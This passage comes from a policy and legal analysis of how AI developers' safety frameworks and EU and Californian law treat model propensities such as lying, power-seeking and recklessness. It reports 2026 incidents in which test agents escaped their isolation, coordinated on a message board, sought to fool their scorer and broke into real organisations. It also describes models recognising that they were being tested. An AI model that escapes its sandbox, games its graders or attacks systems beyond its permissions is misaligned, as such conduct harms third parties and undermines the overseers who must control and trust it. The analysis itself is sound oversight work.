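**OpenAI** defines its three tiers for loss of control by what a model can do, though it names misalignment as a possible cause of the risk. A model in the second tier can reliably evade detection, for example by exploiting gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so". OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, apart from the parts on AI self-improvement.

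OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still treats as the foundation of its approach, also tracks categories of capability. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on LessWrong, hacking ability is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, so a capability determines when OpenAI has to guard against a harmful propensity.

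METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, published an example framework that companies could use as a template. It was drawn mainly from the Code and also defined its tiers by capability.

### When a change in behaviour leads to a new assessment

The companies also rely mostly on capability to decide when to assess a model again. Google reassesses an updated model if the update brings meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. At its six-monthly check, OpenAI considers an update to the Model Report unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. But the Code also treats a material change in propensity as a possible reason for an update.

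None of these three rules would require a new assessment for an update like the hypothetical agent B's, which increased how often it took unauthorised actions but did not improve its skills.

Some rules might apply when a model's behaviour changes. OpenAI promises to update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. xAI may run further tests for a similar reason. For models it uses only internally, Anthropic's trigger is a significant increase in risk, which could come from worse behaviour. But a company can apply these rules only if it suspects that the behaviour has changed.

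### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's framework of 20 August 2025 set a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" as a condition for deploying a system (xAI, 2025). The version dated 30 December kept the condition word for word (xAI, 2025).

MASK is a public benchmark for honesty. Evaluators first ask a model a neutral question to test its knowledge, then pressure it to say something else. For instance, they might ask whether a certain heater is likely to catch fire, then tell the model to reassure a worried customer on the manufacturer's behalf. If the model answered "yes" to the neutral question but tells the customer that the heater is safe, it has lied.

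Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also uses the MASK benchmark, which has 1,000 scenarios. It counts a refusal or an evasive answer as honest, so a model can score well without being informative, as long as it doesn't contradict what it knows.

xAI's condition is a propensity threshold because the neutral question establishes that the model has the knowledge, and the score then counts how often it says otherwise. The model could have told the truth or declined to answer. This separates propensity from capability more cleanly than many tests for hallucination do.

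A rate below 1 in 2 allows up to 499 lies in 1,000 scenarios. Every scenario pushes the model to lie, so the limit doesn't mean that a model may lie in half of all ordinary conversations. But the limit is lenient, and xAI didn't require a margin for error. A model that lied in 480 of the 1,000 scenarios would meet the limit even though the 95% confidence interval for its rate would extend from about 45% to 51%.

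xAI was much stricter about dangerous knowledge. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI classed this as a limit on misuse, but evaluators also count readiness to answer harmful requests as a propensity. On that view xAI had two propensity limits, one ten times as strict as the other.

### The criticism of the limit

xAI tested honesty because it thought that propensities such as deception and sycophancy (excessive flattery) might increase the risk of loss of control. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post that appeared about two weeks after the August framework, objected that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". The author reposted it a week later and noted that xAI had not replied.

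The criticism is right that a pass would show little. In MASK, a model lies to satisfy its instructions, whereas in most loss-of-control scenarios it deceives the people who are supposed to be in charge of it, and a model could easily do one without the other. xAI itself acknowledged that a model might behave differently if it recognised the test. A bad score would still be relevant to oversight, because staff need to be able to rely on a model's answer when they ask what it has done.

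The limit's advantage was that anyone with access to the model could check whether the model met it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it assessed below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions. Even a poorly chosen number was an improvement on such thresholds, and xAI could have tightened it.

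The number may also have been legally binding for six months. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, and xAI wrote the December version to comply with that law. From 1 January 2026, California's Attorney General could arguably have sued xAI for deploying a model that lied in half of the scenarios. xAI might have replied that it had only said it "may use" MASK as a benchmark, but the deployment condition was definite.

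The June 2026 framework contains neither MASK nor the limit on restricted questions, but is otherwise closer to the Code. xAI now commits to evaluating capabilities, propensities and affordances, to carrying out a full risk assessment at least once a year, and to releasing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It still gives "a propensity for deceiving the user" as an example of what it tests for. But a prosecutor would find it much harder to prove that xAI should not have accepted a risk than to compare a MASK score with 50%, as was possible before.

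### The Code World Model report

Meta had not signed the Code by May 2026, yet its report on Code World Model (CWM) has a separate chapter on propensities. CWM writes and analyses computer code. It is fairly small, with 32 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), and anyone can download it.

Meta's team defines unsafe propensities as tendencies that emerge "without being explicitly taught" and conflict with the model's intended use or with safety standards. This definition is narrower than the Code's, which would also cover a harmful tendency that a developer trained into a model on purpose.

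The chapter reports one assessment, which measured honesty using the MASK benchmark. The team used the instructions and settings that made CWM most capable because it assumed users would choose the same ones. It also tested three other downloadable models for comparison. The table shows rates of lying, calculated by subtracting the published honesty scores from 100%.

| Model | Share of all scenarios | Share of scenarios where the model's knowledge was clear |
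|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 11.3% | 12.7% |
| CWM, reasoning visible | 37.3% | 44.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| CWM, reasoning hidden | 47.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | 48.0% | 51.6% |

The two columns differ because the first counts a model as honest whenever evaluators can't tell what it knows. For CWM with its reasoning hidden, this happens in about 14% of the scenarios, since 47.4/55.2 ≈ 0.86. Meta's team prefers the second measure, which it considers more accurate and more conservative.

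xAI's condition didn't specify which measure to use, and the choice would have mattered. All five results meet xAI's limit on the first measure, but only two do on the second. Llama's 50.2% is too close to the limit to judge.

CWM writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning often reveals its knowledge or uncertainty. The judge, another language model, recorded fewer lies when it could read the reasoning. This lower rate is relevant to users who see the reasoning, while users who read only the answer face the higher rate.

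The team then tried longer instructions, which told CWM to describe the request, state what it knew, discuss any conflict openly and explain its decision. With the reasoning hidden, the rate of lying on the stricter measure fell from 55.2% to 43.2%, which would have brought CWM within xAI's limit. The team doesn't know whether the instructions make CWM worse at other tasks. Anyone can also download the model and run it without them.

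### What Meta left out, and how the result counted

Meta's team also tested CWM for power-seeking and for resistance to human correction (failures of corrigibility). It reports that these tests "did not reveal any concerning findings" but omits the results because it considers the research too immature to interpret meaningfully.

That is a fair reason for caution, since a precise-looking rate from a poor test could mislead readers. But the team still gives the reassuring conclusion, which nobody outside Meta can check. The team would have done better to publish the methods and results with a warning, or to say only that the tests were inconclusive.

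The honesty result seems to have had little influence on the overall judgement. Meta rated CWM's risk as "moderate" in the areas that its framework treats as potentially catastrophic, and tested the model's capabilities in two of them, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. For example, CWM solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges, while the other models solved between 7 and 11. Meta set no maximum rate of lying and didn't make the longer instructions a condition of release.

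The introduction mentions that CWM shows undesirable propensities at rates similar to most of the other models, just before giving the "moderate" rating. This comparison is a good argument about misuse, because a criminal who can already download an equally capable model gains little from CWM. It is a weaker argument about propensities, because a programmer who relies on a false statement from CWM is not helped by the fact that Qwen3-Coder lies about as often, unless they would otherwise have used Qwen3-Coder. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is also free to download, lied far less.

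### Claude Opus 4.6 and its sabotage report

Companies publish system cards with new models to describe their tests and safeguards, and some include long alignment assessments. Apollo Research found Claude Opus 4.6 so aware of being tested that the results were unreliable. Anthropic (2026) explained on 10 February how it had applied its policy to that model.

Anthropic's policy at the time required a written case about misalignment once a model crossed a capability threshold, roughly the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The case had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 didn't cross the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like.

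Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage, because when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised one for every later frontier model with clearly greater capabilities.

Capability triggered both the formal requirement and the voluntary promise. In its explanation, Anthropic doesn't link the release, any safeguard or the extra report to a finding about how Opus 4.6 tends to behave. On the public evidence, propensity findings changed how Anthropic described the model but not what it decided to do with it. They may have had an effect during development, for instance if Anthropic retrained the model after a bad result, but the explanation wouldn't show this.

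Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that reassuring results would have been weak grounds for relaxing a safeguard. A bad result would have been more informative, but Anthropic had not specified what bad result would stop a release.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced this policy and introduced the regular Risk Reports. Under the current version, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide on any resulting changes to deployment. They see evidence about capabilities and propensities together, so a propensity finding can change their decision, though no particular finding requires them to change it.

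### What only the AI Office can see

Signatories send their full Model Reports to the AI Office. The Code requires them to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive details. None of the four frameworks refers to a published summary of a Model Report. OpenAI publishes details of its assessments in system cards instead. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with some redactions, but it writes them under its own policy, so they may not match what it sends to the AI Office.

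As a result, the public can't tell how much propensity affects companies' decisions in practice. xAI's unpublished tiers might include a limit on deception. OpenAI might measure how often its models try to evade monitoring, and Google might have a figure in mind for "very unlikely". A company might have delayed a model because of a bad propensity result, or treated an update as "similarly safe" without testing its behaviour. Outsiders also can't see whether the AI Office has questioned any of these decisions.

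Meta's report shows that a company can test for power-seeking without publishing the figures, so a missing result in a system card is weak evidence that the company didn't run the test. The AI Office could reduce this uncertainty without revealing trade secrets by publishing totals, such as how many Model Reports include a propensity test for loss of control and how many signatories use propensities in their tiers.

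## The 2026 agent break-ins as a test of propensity claims

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Both companies attributed the incidents partly to their models' propensities. Regulators and prosecutors have focused on harm, foreseeability and missing safeguards, and have used the models' tendencies mainly as evidence of what a company knew.

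### What happened

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Many of them got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale to the public.

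Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, added a fourth and analysed the first three in depth. In each case, a Claude model had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and it attacked real organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 placed malware in a public repository and gained access to a security company's database.

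### Three kinds of claim

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Agents can find unknown security flaws and combine them in an attack | Agents working together achieved things that one agent probably could not | Not a main subject |
| Propensity | Cheating, persistence, unauthorised communication, adopting other agents' goals | Strong interest in how the test was scored; ethical doubts seldom stopped an agent | Recklessness; disregard of evidence that the setting was real |
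| Affordance | Reduced safeguards, very long runs, a shared service with unknown flaws | Tens of thousands of agents running at once | Internet access that an error left open |

The evidence is strongest for capability, because the attacks succeeded. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI's first public statement stressed its models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It is less clear how much of the capability belonged to individual agents and how much to the group. The agents shared discoveries and divided the work, so a test of single agents would underestimate what they could do together.

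**Affordance.** Companies can check claims about access against their configuration records. Claude had a working internet connection from the start because of the error. OpenAI's agents had no direct connection and obtained one by exploiting a flaw, so their internet access was what Sharkey and colleagues call a reachable capability. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. That is probably right, but it doesn't explain why the models attacked real organisations once connected.

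Anthropic defines recklessness as models' "propensity to keep trying to solve their task" even when this could cause harm. It also found "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly wrote in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation. By September, it had concluded that Claude's written reasoning alone did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed.

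Experiments contributed to this change of view. The researchers restarted a model partway through an incident, changed the evidence it could see and recorded what it did next. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The table shows how often it acted against that company in the repeated runs.

| Change to the evidence | Runs with action against the real company |
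|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An explicit instruction not to access it | 0% |

The model responded strongly to signs that the attack was unauthorised and hardly at all to further proof that the company was real. Voudouris and colleagues recommend this kind of measurement. By contrast, clearer signs that Mythos 5 was on the real internet made little difference to its actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

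A single transcript can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is. Another of Anthropic's models had stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real. When the researchers re-ran it from that moment, it stopped in only about 5.5% of runs, so its original decision may have been luck.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports its claims about propensity with training records. Complex forms of cheating and severe cases of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour by mistake. These records are better evidence of a tendency than the break-in alone, because they show the pattern across many earlier tasks.

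A more specific claim is that the agents were interested in scoring. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and 97 of them showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%. The agents wrongly thought it would check how they had obtained their answers, and they hoped to learn how to fool it. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, but almost none stopped for that reason.

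The evidence for these motives is fairly good because the agents stated them openly. But the investigators had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to classify them. They did not have time to check its classification of motives in detail.

### From a test to ordinary use

None of these findings gives a rate for ordinary work, because the tests combined several unusual conditions. One was the number of tasks that may have had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about

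(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents to coincide. But impossible tasks also occur in office work, for instance when a user asks an assistant to update a deleted file. In Anthropic's simulations of software work outside cybersecurity, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its test environment in 59% of runs. Anthropic still considers the behaviour behind its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The simulations weaken that conclusion, although they too used tasks that the model could not complete within the rules.

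The participation rate also depends on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents that used the message board, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the total was 30,000, 2.3% of them took part. The 700 cases were also not independent, because agents recruited and encouraged one another. A few early decisions may have led to hundreds of the later ones.

Both companies had also switched off safeguards to measure their models' full hacking ability. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of a model's "propensity" to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. If the original rate were 20%, a hundredfold fall would leave 0.2%, or 2,000 cases in a million such tasks. The experiments show that the instructions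 and software have a large effect, but they don't measure how often customers' tasks create a similar incentive.

Another difficulty is that the models treated their surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic recreated its incidents in a simulated environment, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In all of these runs, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake, and an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. In a simplified recreation of the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, Mythos 5 never attacked. A regulator who asked for Mythos 5's propensity to break into other systems could receive 82% or 0%, depending on the scenario.

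Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the research model themselves, and agreed not to examine whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The news site The Decoder reported that METR thinks a full investigation should cover these questions. The investigators' findings are strong evidence of what the agents did that week, but much weaker evidence of what the same models would do for a customer.

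### Serious incidents under the Code

Commitment 9 of the EU Code deals with events. It requires signatories to track, document and report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle. The deadline for the first report runs from the day a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
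- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying itself to an outside computer;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the breach is enough to start the five-day period. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack, which would put the deadline at 25 July. An OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May, but that could not have started the period for a breach that happened in July.

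Companies that have not signed the Code may have more room to argue that a break-in is not a serious incident. The AI Act's definition of that term, in the 2024 text, lists harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, but doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches.

Propensity becomes relevant in the root cause analysis. A signatory must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguard failures. It must also report related patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses. The Code doesn't mention propensity here, so a company might name only the configuration error and leave the attack itself unexplained. A complete analysis should cover the model's tendencies whenever they help explain what it did.

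The Code's timetable allows more time for such findings. The first report can leave out the root cause analysis. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Anthropic could describe the open connection in July, but needed about six more weeks to reach its conclusions about recklessness and biased reasoning.

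Under the Code, serious incidents and near misses, including those involving a similar model, can also be grounds for updating a Model Report. A company that had judged the risk acceptable because its agents seldom exceed their permissions would have to ask whether that claim was still credible.

### Does the research exemption apply?

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. In October, the Commission asked both companies for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected organisations in the EU. On 4 December, a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count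 as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such research, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception. OpenAI never intended to sell the research model behind most of the attack, and Anthropic's incidents happened in tests it normally runs before a release. On a plain reading, the exemption covers much of this activity.

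One possible reply from the Commission is that the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which fits an accidental escape poorly.

The Commission could also point to the Act's preamble, which states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. In the Code, signatories recognise that they should assess risks during development, both before and after a model goes on the market. These passages help show the purpose of the rules, but neither a preamble nor a voluntary code can cancel an exemption in the Act.

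A stronger argument would concern the models that the companies did sell. Once a model is on the market, its provider has to assess its risks, and evidence from earlier tests is relevant to that assessment even if the tests were done for research. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack and is now on sale. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered this only in August, months after it had published its reasons for releasing the finished model. The Commission could ask whether adequate monitoring would have revealed the incident in time.

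All the break-ins took place before 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The duties had applied for a year by then, but the companies might argue that the Commission can't fine them for conduct before that date. The exemption doesn't make break-ins lawful, because Article 2(8) requires research to comply with other EU law.

### California's lawsuit

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, names two older laws in its caption rather than SB 53. One prohibits unfair competition, including misleading business practices, and the other lets public authorities act against a public nuisance. The case doesn't depend on whether the AI Act covers research. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes it as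 a case about deceptive safety claims and models that could put the public at risk.

In a complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The Attorney General attributes the attack to the company's decisions and rejects the description of the AI as "rogue". The complaint also includes allegations that OpenAI assured the public that its tests were isolated and closely monitored, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own policies.

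One allegation does concern propensity, though it doesn't use the word. OpenAI was allegedly "well aware" that its models behave unpredictably and often take destructive, deceptive and adversarial actions to complete their tasks. The Attorney General cites this tendency to argue that OpenAI should have expected an attack and taken more care. The tendency is not itself the alleged offence, and the state doesn't need to establish its exact rate.

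The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. To make much use of that number, an evaluator would need to know how many runs there were and what counted as losing control. A few clear cases may be enough to show a court that the company had been warned, but OpenAI must have known about them before the attack, and some of the 80 may have come later.

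Similarly, a coalition of 15 states objected that the model had operated without adequate safeguards or oversight, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The reported issue in the EU is also whether the companies assessed and reduced the risk.

### What a company knew

A propensity finding can damage a company most when it predates the harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, based on the company's technical report, that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. On 27 June, security staff linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. They advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over part of the company's research infrastructure.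 OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before agents regained internet access.

OpenAI can reply that the agents exploited a different, previously unknown flaw. This is only a partial defense, because the company could not have predicted the exact route but had evidence that agents with this kind of task tended to look for one. OpenAI can also reply that the leaders handling the July response did not understand why the message board mattered, but this may show poor communication rather than a lack of warning.

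Anthropic's disclosure about how it trained Mythos 5 might be even more useful to a plaintiff. The company trained two versions, only one of which practised accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the range Anthropic had seen before. Employees found it much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

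A plaintiff could present this as a choice of convenience over safety. Anthropic could answer that the difference was too small to be a warning, and that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. Both arguments depend on how precise the tests were. A small difference between two versions is weak evidence that Anthropic knew of the risk if repeated tests of the same version vary by as much.

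The public knows about the two versions only because Anthropic investigated and published the result. This raises the worry that using propensity findings as evidence of knowledge will discourage companies from investigating. Suppose company A tests its agent on 10,000 tasks and finds that it exceeds its permissions in 50 of them, while company B never runs the test. Later, both companies' agents break into outside systems. If liability depends on what a company actually knew, B is in a better legal position because it didn't run the test.

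The problem is smaller if the legal standard is what a careful company would have known. B's failure to test then counts against it, and under the EU Code, B would also have failed to assess its model properly. A can then use its test results to show that it took suitable precautions, and they would hurt its case mainly if it ignored them.

Companies would still have some incentive to avoid clear findings, which they could do by running vague tests or not writing down a rate. The Code addresses part of this problem by stating that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that doesn't bind a court in California. California's rules of evidence prevent a plaintiff from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, but they give no similar general protection to tests carried out before it. Legislators could add limited protection for companies that test thoroughly,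 report the results promptly and act on them. If they protected every test result, a company could document a dangerous tendency, do nothing about it and keep the evidence out of court.
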